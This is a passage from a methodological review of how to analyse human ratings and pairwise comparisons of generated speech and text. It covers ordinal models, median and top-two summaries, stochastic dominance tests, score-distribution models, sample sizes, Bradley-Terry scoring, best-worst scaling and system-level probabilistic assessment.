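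There is some reason to suspect a small effect of this kind. The researchers calculated the linear model's p-values with software that adjusts for the limited number of participants and items, but they took the ordinal model's p-values from a package that uses a normal distribution and makes no such adjustment. The design with 50 items per system and three ratings per text requires only 12 participants, few enough for the adjustment to matter. It should matter much less in the larger experiments, which needed up to 400 participants.

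The claim that 50 items can replace 100 is also surprisingly strong. In the earlier compression example, a latent gain of 0.5 standard deviations appeared in the ratings as 0.47 standard deviations in the middle of the scale and 0.41 near the ceiling. Observing latent quality directly would therefore save only about 12% of the ratings in the middle and about a third near the ceiling. An ordinal model uses only the categories, so it can't save more than that.

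The calculation assumes that raters and texts don't differ systematically, but such differences could account for much of the rest. When some raters are very lenient and others very strict, many ratings pile up at the two ends of the scale, where a real improvement barely changes the recorded ratings. An ordinal model allows for this compression, unlike a linear one. This would be consistent with the ordinal model's advantage growing with variation and nearly vanishing without it. Rerunning the simulation with two equal systems would show how much of the advantage remains once both tests have the same false-positive rate.

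Šimkovic and colleagues tested the general idea more fairly by studying ceiling and floor effects under several distributions, using different models to generate the data and to analyse it. Errors generally grew as scores approached the limits of the scale, and in some cases the methods gave stronger support to a wrong conclusion. With discrete data, rank-based tests did best among the standard methods, though a model chosen to suit a bounded scale could do better. These results support the view that averaging loses information near the ends of a scale, but they don't confirm that an ordinal model halves the number of items needed.

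### Simulations in which the t test does well

Defenders of averaging also cite simulations. Norman's *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* (2010) answers reviewers who reject parametric tests because the sample is small, the data aren't normally distributed or the data come from Likert scales. Norman argues that studies going back to the 1930s consistently show these tests to be robust.

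De Winter and Dodou (2010) directly compared the t test with the Mann-Whitney test on single items in *Five-Point Likert Items*. They defined 14 distributions of answers, from nearly unanimous agreement to a sharp split between the extremes, and drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each of 98 combinations. They used groups of 10, 30 and 200, as well as groups of unequal size. Neither test's false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5% by more than three percentage points, and the two tests had similar power for most pairs of distributions.

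De Winter and Dodou measured false positives by drawing both samples from the same distribution. Two systems with identical latent quality and the same thresholds produce identical distributions of ratings, however uneven the thresholds are. Any false positives must then come from small samples or awkwardly shaped distributions, and the t test works well with both. In one simulation that Šimkovic and colleagues review, researchers stretched the same underlying scores in 35 different ways. The false-positive rate stayed between 2.8% and 5.1% even for the worst-performing type of stretching, which resembled a floor effect.

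G and H have equal latent averages but unequal distributions. Liddell and Kruschke count a significant result for this pair as a false alarm. By de Winter and Dodou's definition, it is a correct detection because the distributions differ. The two sets of simulations are therefore compatible, and running more of either kind wouldn't settle which definition an evaluator should use.

De Winter and Dodou also counted any significant result between two different distributions as a success, whether or not the averages were far apart. In one comparison, the shares from 1 to 5 were 15%, 5%, 15%, 25% and 40% in one group and 1%, 4%, 50%, 30% and 15% in the other. With 200 ratings in each group, the t test missed the difference 71% of the time and the Mann-Whitney test only 9%. But the t test compares averages, and these were close, at 3.70 and 3.54. The cumulative shares also cross, and changing each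 gap between codes by about 22% in the least favourable direction would reverse the order of the averages, so detecting the difference more often doesn't make it clearer which group is better.

Averaging also generally loses little power when groups differ only by a shift. One study reviewed by Šimkovic and colleagues sorted continuous scores into two to ten categories and compared linear regression with probit regression. Linear regression generally did well, losing noticeable power only when the scale had seven or more categories and the scores were heavily skewed.

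The same review describes a dispute over a ceiling effect. In 2008, Schnall reported that people who had read words related to cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found no difference, and Schnall replied that too many of their participants had chosen the highest rating. A critic then simulated ratings with a similar ceiling. A t test detected an effect of the original size between 70% and 84% of the time, so the ceiling probably doesn't explain the failed replication.

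### How often the harmful conditions occur

The simulations that found serious errors differ from those that found few mainly in assuming unequal latent spreads. Šimkovic and colleagues quote researchers who had examined large datasets for many years and had never seen a treatment that changed the spread while leaving the averages exactly equal. This is a fair reason to doubt that false alarms like the one between G and H are common in practice. It is a weaker reason to doubt inversions and misses, which need only a modest difference in averages and a larger one in spread, as with J and K. Generative systems may also differ in spread more than most treatments do, because a setting that makes output more varied can produce both better and worse sentences.

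Replacing the t test with a rank test doesn't remove the problem. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical survey in which college students report more sadness on average than marines, but marines are more likely to answer "never" and also more likely to answer "always". Both tests rank the students as sadder.

Schnuerch and colleagues propose examining the whole distributions of ratings before testing any average. They consider four models, in which the two groups are identical, differ by a constant shift of the thresholds, differ by stochastic dominance without a constant shift, or differ in a more complex way. They compare the models using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the ratings than another.

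Each simulation assumed one of these patterns in advance. De Winter and Dodou measured false positives with identical groups. Howcroft and Rieser simulated average differences that amount to a shift. The comparison of G and H is an example of the complex case.

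## Reporting the distribution of scores

A researcher who publishes the share of ratings in each category doesn't need to choose numeric codes or assume a latent distribution. Readers usually want something shorter, such as a median or the percentage of satisfied listeners. These summaries don't assume equal steps between categories, but each discards some information, and they rank systems A and B differently.

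### Category shares and cumulative curves

A stacked bar shows each system's five shares end to end: 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50% for A, and 0%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 15% for B. The end segments are easy to compare because they line up at a common edge, but the middle segments start at different places, so readers have to judge their lengths by eye.

Plotting the cumulative shares as curves makes it easy to see that A and B cross between "fair" and "good". A stacked bar chart contains the same information, but the crossing is much harder to see.

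Seufert (2019), in *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores*, recommends reporting the five counts. Readers can use them to calculate a MOS or any of the summaries in this section. The counts don't record who gave each rating or which sentence it was for. If half of A's ratings are "excellent", every listener may love half of the sentences, or half of the listeners may love all of them. An engineer would want to know which, because only the first case has a set of bad sentences to fix.

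### Medians and top-two shares

The median of B's ratings is "good". A's median depends on the convention, because exactly half of its ratings are "good" or lower. Seufert takes the lowest category at which the cumulative share reaches 50%, which makes A's median "good" and ties it with B. The more common rule averages the two middle ratings, "good" (4) and "excellent" (5). This gives A a median of 4.5 and ranks it above B, but the median was supposed to avoid averaging category codes. If one listener changed a rating of A from "good" to "excellent", A's median would be "excellent" under both rules.

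Medians also hide real differences on short scales. System C, with shares of 10%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%, has a median of "good". Seufert's rule therefore ties it with A, although A stochastically dominates it. Lewis and Sauro note that the median of a five-point scale can take only nine values, however many people respond, and that four of those require an even number of ratings. An interpolated median is finer, and gives 4.5 for A, 4.1 for C and 3.9 for B. However, it again assumes equal spacing, because it treats ratings as evenly spread within categories of equal width.

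The top-two share counts ratings of "good" or "excellent", and the bottom-two share counts "poor" or "bad". B does better on both, with 75% against 70% at the top and 5% against 20% at the bottom. Both shares are easy to understand because they are proportions of ratings. But the top-two share is also an average, with the categories from "bad" to "excellent" coded 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. This coding counts only the step from "fair" to "good", which makes the spacing as uneven as possible. If every "excellent" rating of A became "good", its top-two share would stay at 70%. The choice of cutoff also matters, since A has a much larger share of "excellent" ratings than B.

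### Probability of superiority and ridit scores

Suppose we draw one rating of A and one of B at random. The probability of superiority is the chance that A's is higher, with ties counted as half. A's "excellent" beats anything lower from B, its "good" beats "fair" or lower, and its "fair" beats "poor":

$$P(A > B) = 0.50\times0.85 + 0.20\times0.25 + 0.10\times0.05 = 0.48$$

A's rating is the higher of the two with probability 0.48, and the two ratings tie with probability 0.22. Counting each tie as half a win, the probability of superiority is 0.48 + 0.11 = 0.59, so A comes out ahead on this measure. The Mann-Whitney test uses the same count of wins and ties.

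This summary discards the size of each win. In 30% of all pairs, A is rated "excellent" and B "good", and these narrow wins make up most of the 48% of pairs that A wins. A pair in which A is rated "bad" and B "good" counts as much for B as a narrow win does for A.

Replacing each category's code with a ridit score and averaging gives the same probability of superiority. A category's ridit is the share of ratings below it in a reference group, plus half the share in it. With B as the reference, the ridits of the five categories are 0, 0.025, 0.15, 0.55 and 0.925. B's average ridit is always 0.5 because B is the reference, and A's is 0.59, which is the probability of superiority.

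Ridits replace equal steps with steps that depend on how often the reference group used each category. Here the step from "good" to "excellent" is 15 times as large as the step from "bad" to "poor", because few of B's ratings are near the bottom. A hospital worried about rare, terrible sentences would want nearly the opposite weighting.

With three or more systems, the probability of superiority may not produce a ranking. Suppose system X always gets "fair", Y gets 55% "good" and 45% "bad", and Z gets 45% "excellent" and 55% "poor". Y beats X with probability 0.55, X beats Z with probability 0.55, and Z beats Y with probability 0.70. Calculating ridits from the pooled ratings removes this cycle and ranks the systems Z, X, Y. But if the researcher drops Z, Y moves ahead of X, even though the ratings of X and Y haven't changed.

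| Summary | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, by Seufert's rule | Good | Good | Tie |
| Median, averaging the middle two | 4.5 | 4 | A |
| Share "excellent" | 0.50 | 0.15 | A |
| Top-two share | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
| Bottom-two share (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.05 | B |
| Probability of superiority | 0.59 | 0.41 | A |

With 100 independent ratings of each system, a Mann-Whitney test favours A (p ≈ .02) and a test comparing the shares of ratings in the bottom two categories favours B (p ≈ .001). Neither test assumes anything about the spacing between scale points. More data won't settle this disagreement, because A is more likely to win a random comparison and B is less likely to get a very low rating. An evaluator has to decide which matters.

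### Testing for dominance

When one system dominates another, every summary in the table either favours it or shows a tie. The difficulty is establishing dominance from a sample. Seufert gives the ratings of two stimuli from a crowdsourced study:

| | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 2 | 11 | 25 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 2.39 |
| Stimulus 3 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 21 | 3 | 2.79 |

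Compared with stimulus 2, stimulus 3 has a much smaller share of ratings at or below "poor" and at or below "fair", and a slightly smaller share at or below "good". But 19.1% of its ratings are "bad", against 17.7% for stimulus 2, so neither stimulus dominates the other. Stimulus 3 would have dominated if one person had rated it "poor" instead of "bad". This exception is also harmless in practice, because the order of the averages would reverse only if each gap between codes changed by about 94% in the least favourable direction.

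Seufert also describes a weaker condition, second-order dominance, which compares running totals of the cumulative shares. A system that meets it against another has an average at least as high under any codes whose steps never get larger towards the top of the scale. B nearly meets this condition against A. B's running totals are 0, 0.05, 0.30 and 1.15, and A's are 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.10, so B has the lower, better total at every point except the last.

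Some significance tests for dominance assume that dominance holds and look for a violation. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) used such tests to compare the language model GPT-4o with people on emotion recognition. The tests rejected the hypothesis that people dominated GPT-4o and did not reject the reverse (p = .86 in one comparison). The paper treats this as confirmation that GPT-4o dominated, but a high p-value means only that the sample contained no clear violation, and a small sample may not contain one even if dominance is false.

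The stricter approach assumes there is no dominance unless the better system is significantly ahead at every cut. This can be too demanding. A dominates C, but their shares are equal at the two lowest cuts, so A would pass at most 5% of the time, no matter how many ratings the researcher collected.

Schnuerch and colleagues note that the usual Kolmogorov-Smirnov test assumes continuous data, and cite a 2013 test by Yalonetzky for ordered categories. Their own method gives each group separate thresholds on a standard normal curve, which can reproduce any set of shares. Let $d_k$ be the difference between the groups' thresholds at cut $k$. One group dominates if every $d_k$ has the same sign, and the evidence for dominance over an unrestricted pattern is the Bayes factor

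$$\frac{P(\text{all } d_k > 0 \text{ given the ratings})}{P(\text{all } d_k > 0 \text{ before seeing them})}$$

Schnuerch and colleagues applied this to a survey from March 2020, in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how well President Trump and their state officials were responding to the pandemic. Trump received more "excellent" ratings than state officials did (24% against 21%), but also many more "poor" ratings (32% against 8%). The data favored the unrestricted model by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so they argue that it makes little sense to ask who was rated higher overall.

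Splitting the respondents by party removed the crossing. Republicans rated Trump higher than their state officials and Democrats rated him lower, and within each party, one distribution of ratings dominated the other. Someone comparing A and B could look for a similar split, since A might be better on ordinary sentences and worse on names and numbers.

Within each party, the Bayes factor for dominance was only about 7, despite more than 5,000 respondents and, among Democrats, very large gaps. This is close to the maximum, because the Bayes factor divides the probability of dominance given the data, which can't exceed 1, by its probability beforehand. If dominance had a 14% chance beforehand, the Bayes factor can't exceed about 7. The method also uses only the counts for each group, so it can't account for the same people rating both. This is a limitation for listening tests, where each listener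 usually hears several systems.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) tests for "almost" dominance, which tolerates small violations, and extends the test to language models scored on several metrics at once. This tolerance makes sense for stimuli 2 and 3, where the violation is tiny. It would not help with A and B, whose curves differ almost as much in one direction as in the other.

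### Dissatisfied users behind an average

Customers who get bad service may leave, so telephone and video companies have a practical reason to look beyond the average. In *QoE beyond the MOS*, Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016) argue that a provider needs to know whether, say, 95% of its users are satisfied, which can't be determined from a MOS. (QoE is quality of experience, the field's term for quality as users perceive it.) Reporting the standard deviation as well helps but isn't enough, as Hoßfeld and colleagues show by constructing several distributions that have the same mean (3.5) and standard deviation (0.968) but different medians.

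They then reanalysed a test in which 20 people rated 86 speech conditions. A condition could have a MOS above 3 even when about 30% of its ratings were "poor" or "bad". At a MOS of around 4, only about 80% of ratings were "good" or "excellent".

Engineers have long used a planning tool called the E-model to estimate such percentages from the MOS. It links a MOS of 3.0 to 21% "poor or worse" and 45% "good or better", and these links are based mostly on data from the 1970s and 1980s. In the speech test, Hoßfeld and colleagues found that the E-model underestimated the share of dissatisfied listeners by up to 14 percentage points and overestimated the share of satisfied listeners by up to 17 points.

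A newer conversion rule, based on the binomial distribution, would have the same weakness if it used only the MOS. In a study of page loading times with 72 participants, the ratings closely followed this distribution, as if each person tossed four biased coins and added one to the number of heads. The MOS determines the bias of the coins and therefore the share of ratings at each of the five points. Applied to A and B, the rule predicts that 6.6% of A's ratings and 7.5% of B's are "poor" or "bad". The real figures are 20% and 5%, so the rule wrongly predicts that B has the larger share of low ratings.

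People sometimes accept a service even when they rate its quality as poor. In another study, 32 people carried out tasks on websites of varying speed, rated the quality and said whether it was acceptable. The slowest condition had a MOS of 1.09, but 27% of users still accepted it, presumably because they could finish the task. An evaluator who wants to know whether a synthetic voice is acceptable should therefore ask listeners directly.

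### Describing a distribution with two numbers

Five shares that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers. Researchers in video quality have tried to describe them with two, one for the average and one for the spread. Janowski, Ćmiel and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Score Distribution*, call these $\psi$ and $\rho$. The average $\psi$ limits how much ratings can vary. An average of 3.9 has the smallest possible variance, 0.09, when all ratings are 3 or 4, and the largest, 3.19, when all are 1 or 5. The parameter $\rho$ places the actual variance between these limits:

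$$\text{variance} = \rho\,V_{\min} + (1-\rho)\,V_{\max}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means that raters agree as closely as their average rating allows. When the variance of the ratings is lower than that of a binomial distribution, the model mixes the binomial with the distribution that has the lowest possible variance for that average. When the variance is higher, the model uses a beta-binomial, in which the success probability varies from one rating to the next.

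A's ratings have a variance of 1.89, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.42. B's have a variance of 0.53 and a $\rho$ of 0.87. From the average and $\rho$ alone, the model produces these shares:

| | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, actual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A, model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| B, actual | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
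| B, model | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

If a paper reported only a MOS and a standard deviation for each system, readers would therefore have nearly enough information to reconstruct the crossing. Both parameters are calculated from the codes 1 to 5, so a higher $\psi$ doesn't show which system is better. The reconstructed shares are more useful because readers can calculate any of the ordinal summaries from them.

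Janowski and colleagues fitted the Generalized Score Distribution to the ratings of 1,874 videos, each with at least 24 ratings. At the 5% level, a goodness-of-fit test should reject a correct model for no more than about 5% of videos. The test rejected the Generalized Score Distribution for 3.5%, a normal distribution cut into five categories for 7.3%, and an ordinary normal distribution for 10.6%. A test for too many rejections gave the new model a p-value of 0.997, so there was no sign of excess misfit. They write in the abstract that the model describes the scores correctly "with probability of 99.7%", but a p-value is not the probability that a model is true.

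*Generalised Score Distribution* (Nawała, Janowski and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 1.18 million responses from 33 experiments and again found that the distribution fit better than the normal model cut into categories. The normal model had fixed, evenly spaced thresholds in both comparisons, so neither tested the distribution against an ordinal regression that estimates the thresholds.

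The model can also flag suspicious data. *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P–P Plot* (Nawała, Janowski and colleagues, 2020) treats counts such as 2, 11, 9, 2 and 0 as typical and 9, 0, 10, 5 and 0 as atypical, because the gap at "poor" suggests two different groups of raters. An experiment with many atypical items needs a closer look. For generated speech, though, such a split might be real, for example if an accent bothers only some listeners, and removing the item would then hide the problem.

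### Fits to larger datasets

Saupe, Rusek and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum entropy and quantized metric models for absolute category ratings*, compared six two-parameter models on two datasets. KonIQ-10k has 10,073 images with about 107 crowdsourced ratings each, and VQEG HDTV has 864 videos with 24 laboratory ratings each. Four of the models are "quantized", meaning that they cut a distribution of latent quality at fixed thresholds. The maximum entropy model instead chooses the most even set of five shares that has the required mean and variance, which gives

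$$p_k \propto e^{ak + bk^2}$$

with $a$ and $b$ set to match them.

| Model | KonIQ-10k: mean misfit | KonIQ-10k: rejected | VQEG HDTV: mean misfit | VQEG HDTV: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-logistic | 1.69 | 3.2% | 1.48 | 3.0% |
| Maximum entropy | 1.79 | 5.9% | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Normal | 1.90 | 7.3% | 1.24 | 4.3% |
| Beta | 1.91 | 7.6% | 1.24 | 3.2% |
| Logistic | 1.97 | 5.1% | 1.40 | 2.8% |
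| Generalized Score Distribution | 4.43 | 27.7% | 1.47 | 2.1% |

The G statistic measures misfit here, and it should average about 2 in large samples if the model is right. All six models pass on the videos, but the Generalized Score Distribution fails badly on the images. The images differ from the videos in several ways, including the number of ratings, and a poor fit is much easier to detect with 107 ratings than with 24. VQEG HDTV was also among the datasets on which Janowski and colleagues first tested their model, so the model's success there is not new evidence.

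The logit-logistic model, which fits the images best, puts quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Converted to log-odds, it becomes a logistic model in which "fair" is about 17% narrower than either "poor" or "good". The logistic model with evenly spaced thresholds fits the images slightly worse and the videos slightly better. So evenly spaced thresholds are a reasonable approximation on these data, as long as we accept a bell-shaped latent scale.

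### How many ratings a distribution needs

Estimating a distribution of scores takes more ratings than estimating an average. According to *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic* (2026), ITU recommendations call for at least 24 raters per condition in a laboratory and 35 elsewhere. If half of 24 raters give a particular score, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about ±20 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a system that half of listeners love from one that hardly any do, but not to detect much smaller differences.

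For a share $p$ and an interval of total width $d$, Seufert gives the required number of ratings as

$$n = \frac{4\times1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

An interval of ±5 points ($d = 0.1$) requires 328 to 370 ratings for the stimuli in that paper, 369 for B, and 384 for A. Comparing two shares takes even more: detecting the difference between top-two shares of 70% and 75% with 80% power requires about 1,250 independent ratings of each system.

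Saupe and colleagues measured the error by drawing small samples from an image's ratings and comparing them with the rest. The largest error in any of the five shares averaged 14 percentage points with 10 ratings, 10 points with 20 and 6 points with 40. These figures include noise in the ratings held back for comparison, so the true errors are somewhat smaller. Smoothing the sample with the logit-logistic model helped only slightly, making 20 ratings about as accurate as 22 without it. A rough shape therefore requires somewhere between 25 and 40 ratings per item, and precise shares require several hundred.

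Large datasets of generated images and videos often have few ratings per item. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) describes even 15 ratings per item as impractical at its scale, so it averages at least 3 in its training set and 12 in its test set. With three ratings, a category's share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

Someone comparing whole systems can pool ratings across items, and then adding items is usually better than adding raters. In simulations with a fixed budget, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found more stable rankings with one rating for each of many documents than with two ratings for each of half as many. But with only one rating per item, an engineer can't tell whether A's mixed results come from disagreement between raters or differences between items.

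The formulas for sample size also assume independent ratings, and this assumption can greatly affect the number of raters needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items. On another, it rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis allowed for separate groups of raters working on separate batches.

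## Asking raters to compare instead of rate

An experimenter can avoid rating categories by showing raters two outputs and asking which is better. The answer gives only the order of the two outputs, so nobody has to decide how far "fair" is from "good". A statistical model can then turn many such choices into one score per system. Comparisons leave out some information that ratings record.

### From wins to scores

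When many systems compete, some pairs meet rarely or never, and a system's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to face. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each system $i$ a single score $u_i$ and assuming that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}}$$

The odds that $i$ wins are then $e^{u_i - u_j}$. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Popular language-model leaderboards, such as LM Arena, now use it to rank models from users' votes (*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, 2026).

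Suppose raters compare three speech systems, L, M and N, in pairs, with 100 comparisons per pair. L beats M 60 times, M beats N 75 times and L beats N 70 times. The first two results give odds of 1.5 and 3, which multiply to 4.5, so the model predicts that L will beat N about 82 times. L won only 70, and no set of scores fits all three results exactly. Software therefore finds the scores that make the observed wins most probable, which are 1.08 for L, 0.86 for M and 0 for N. These scores imply win rates of 55% for L over M, 70% for M over N and 75% for L over N.

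As with latent quality, only differences between scores matter, so we have to fix the zero point, here by giving N a score of 0. The size of a difference measures how reliably one system beats another, not how much better it is. If one voice is only very slightly better than another on every sentence, but everyone can hear the difference, it wins every comparison and its estimated lead grows without limit.

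Fang and colleagues point out that if L beats M at least half the time and M beats N at least half the time, the model also requires L's win rate against N to be at least the larger of those two rates. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors and among the earlier systems X, Y and Z, break this rule. If each pair were compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model would still rank those three systems Z, X, Y, because it would then order them by total wins.

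Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that it favours options that many people find acceptable over options that fewer people strongly support.

### What a win leaves out

Two voices that nobody would want to use can produce the same win rate as two excellent ones. A listener who calls both voices "bad" gives ordinal information about their level, without assuming anything about the spacing between labels, and a ranking discards it. *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), which argues for replacing ratings with rankings, therefore goes too far in claiming that rankings lose nothing legitimate, since the extra information in ratings comes from treating labels as numbers. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, recovered some of the information about level by adding the answers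 "Both Good" and "Both Bad".

A single choice also combines every aspect of quality. One listener may prefer the more natural voice and another the one that pronounces names correctly, but their votes don't show why they chose it. In the Indian study, raters first made an overall choice, which they couldn't change later, and then answered questions about six separate qualities.

Comparisons also don't record how severe an error is. Suppose a speech system sounds slightly better than its rival on 90% of medication instructions but drops the word "not" from the other 10%. It wins 90% of comparisons, just as it would if its only fault in that 10% were a slightly odd intonation, even though the difference matters a great deal to a hospital using the system.

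The ratings of systems A and B don't determine which would win a direct comparison, because 22% of random pairs of ratings are ties. If raters comparing the outputs directly split those ties evenly, A would win 59% of comparisons and lead by 0.36 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If they preferred B's output in every tied pair, A would win only 48%.

Some researchers also ask how much better the preferred output is. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had translators compare two translations on a five-level scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. They gave a "much worse" translation 2 penalty points and a "worse" one 1 point, then averaged the points. This restores some information about severity, but also the equal-steps assumption, because one "much worse" judgment counts as much as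 two "worse" judgments.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows. *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) tried both comparisons and ratings on 50 computer-enlarged images, then used category ratings for its full set of 14,000, which has about 98 million possible pairs. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't need every pair, because it can relate two images that were each compared with a third, but it needs enough comparisons to separate images of similar quality.

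Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question by showing a rater four items and asking for the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that these two answers settle the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the two middle items unordered. An item's score is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. If an item appears 80 times and raters choose it as best 40 times and as worst 8 times, it scores 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

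Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both best-worst scaling and ratings to measure how positive or negative people find 3,207 English words and short phrases. Twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten people judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, so each method used about 64,000 judgments. The researchers repeatedly split each method's judgments into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

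The gap was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", at 0.79 against 0.17. There were only 83 of these phrases, and correlations tend to be low within a group of similar items, but that applies to both methods. A footnote reports that scoring the terms by their median or most common rating gave worse results than the mean, which supports averaging, at least for a nine-point scale with twenty raters.

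Kiritchenko and Mohammad also report that best-worst scaling matched the reliability of ratings with three judgments per term instead of ten. But each best-worst judgment requires reading four terms and giving two answers, so three judgments require twelve readings and six answers, compared with ten readings and ten answers for ratings. Reading single words takes almost no time, but most of the saving could disappear if raters had to listen to ten-second recordings instead.

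A best-worst score is also relative to the collection it came from. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 such judgments to measure how intense the praise in a set of sentences was, then converted the scores linearly to a scale from 1 to 7 to compare them with a language model's ratings. A sentence scores close to 7 if raters usually judge its praise more intense than that of the sentences shown with it, even if all the praise in the collection is mild.

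Comparing isn't always easier for raters. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. They tended to think a reply either made sense or did not, and the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question.

### Generative systems as lotteries

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that neither rating nor comparing individual outputs necessarily shows which system a person would prefer. They borrow their argument from economics. They treat a text generator as a lottery, a probability distribution over everything it might write, and define the utility of a text as how good a reader finds it. Averaging a reader's ratings then amounts to estimating the lottery's expected utility.

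A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern states when people's preferences between lotteries match a comparison of expected utilities. Their preferences must satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two systems, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
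- Independence: mixing the same proportion of a third system into both X and Y does not change which the person prefers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think independence often fails. Suppose a company prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, and neither ever produces offensive text. If a small share of offensive replies were mixed into both, the company might be unable to use either and would no longer care which was better, even though X would still have the higher average rating. This is another case of the problem of rare severe failures. Category ratings handle it only a little better than comparisons do, because raters can give an insult nothing lower than "bad", which they can also give a clumsy reply.

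A second difficulty is that people use different parts of a scale. Even if everyone rates both systems, someone who uses a whole scale from 0 to 100 has ten times as much influence on the difference between the averages as someone who uses only the numbers from 0 to 10. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, citing a 2003 proof by Boutilier, say that the averages are comparable if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same two numbers. An experimenter can encourage this in translation by showing raters a correct and an incorrect version, but a story has no single best version to show.

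Their most striking result is that ratings can reverse a preference even when the steps between categories are equal. Suppose a reader's utility $u$ runs from 0 to 5 and she rounds it up to the next whole number, so that 3.1 and 3.9 both become 4. Write $r$ for the amount added by rounding. A system's average rating is then

$$\text{average rating} = E[u] + E[r]$$

where $E$ denotes the average over the system's outputs. If X has the higher average utility, the ratings still put Y ahead whenever

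$$E_X[u] - E_Y[u] < E_Y[r] - E_X[r]$$

For example, suppose every text from X has a utility of 3.9, while half of Y's texts have a utility of 3.1 and half have 4.1. X is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. But rounding up adds 0.1 to each of X's texts and 0.9 to each of Y's, so X then averages 4.0 and Y averages 4.5.

The proof is correct, but large reversals require unusual data. Rounding adds between 0 and 1, so a reversal is possible only if the true averages are less than one category apart. Reversals are also more likely when each system's outputs cluster at particular points within the categories, as in the example. If utilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a category, and stay away from the ends of the scale, rounding can shift the comparison by only about 0.005. With a standard deviation of a fifth of a category, the shift can reach about 0.3. Rounding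 is therefore mainly a problem when a rater finds nearly all of a system's outputs equally good.

### Asking for the chance that one system is better

Two people who agree about every individual story may still prefer different writers, because one prefers the writer who more often has the better story and the other judges each writer by their worst story. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that raters should decide for themselves how to combine their judgments of individual outputs. In their method, system-level probabilistic assessment (SPA), each rater reads several outputs from both systems and answers a question such as "What is the percentage chance that X is a better writer than Y?" The researcher averages the answers and tests whether the average differs from 50%.

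Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried the comparison method on stories by four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. They recruited 100 crowdworkers and kept 90. Each read five prompts with five continuations per prompt, one from each model and one by a human. The researchers expected raters to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, and the human's stories to ada's. They expected raters to be indifferent between the human's stories and davinci's. The same raters also rated the stories from 1 to 5.

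| Comparison | Expected | Average probability (SPA) | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage over ada | Preferred | 0.688 (p < .01) | 0.644 (p < .01) |
| Curie over babbage | Preferred | 0.630 (p < .01) | 0.322 (not significant) |
| Davinci over curie | Preferred | 0.575 (p < .01) | 0.244 (not significant) |
| Human over ada | Preferred | 0.580 (p < .10) | 0.822 (p < .01) |
| Human over davinci | No difference | 0.544 (not significant) | −0.389 (p < .10) |

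At a 10% significance level, after correcting for multiple comparisons, the new method (SPA) matched all five expectations and the average ratings matched two. At the usual 5% level, SPA matched four, because it no longer detected the preference for the human over ada. The average ratings matched three, because they no longer showed an unexpected difference between davinci and the human. They also put the four models in the expected order, although two of the differences between adjacent models were not significant.

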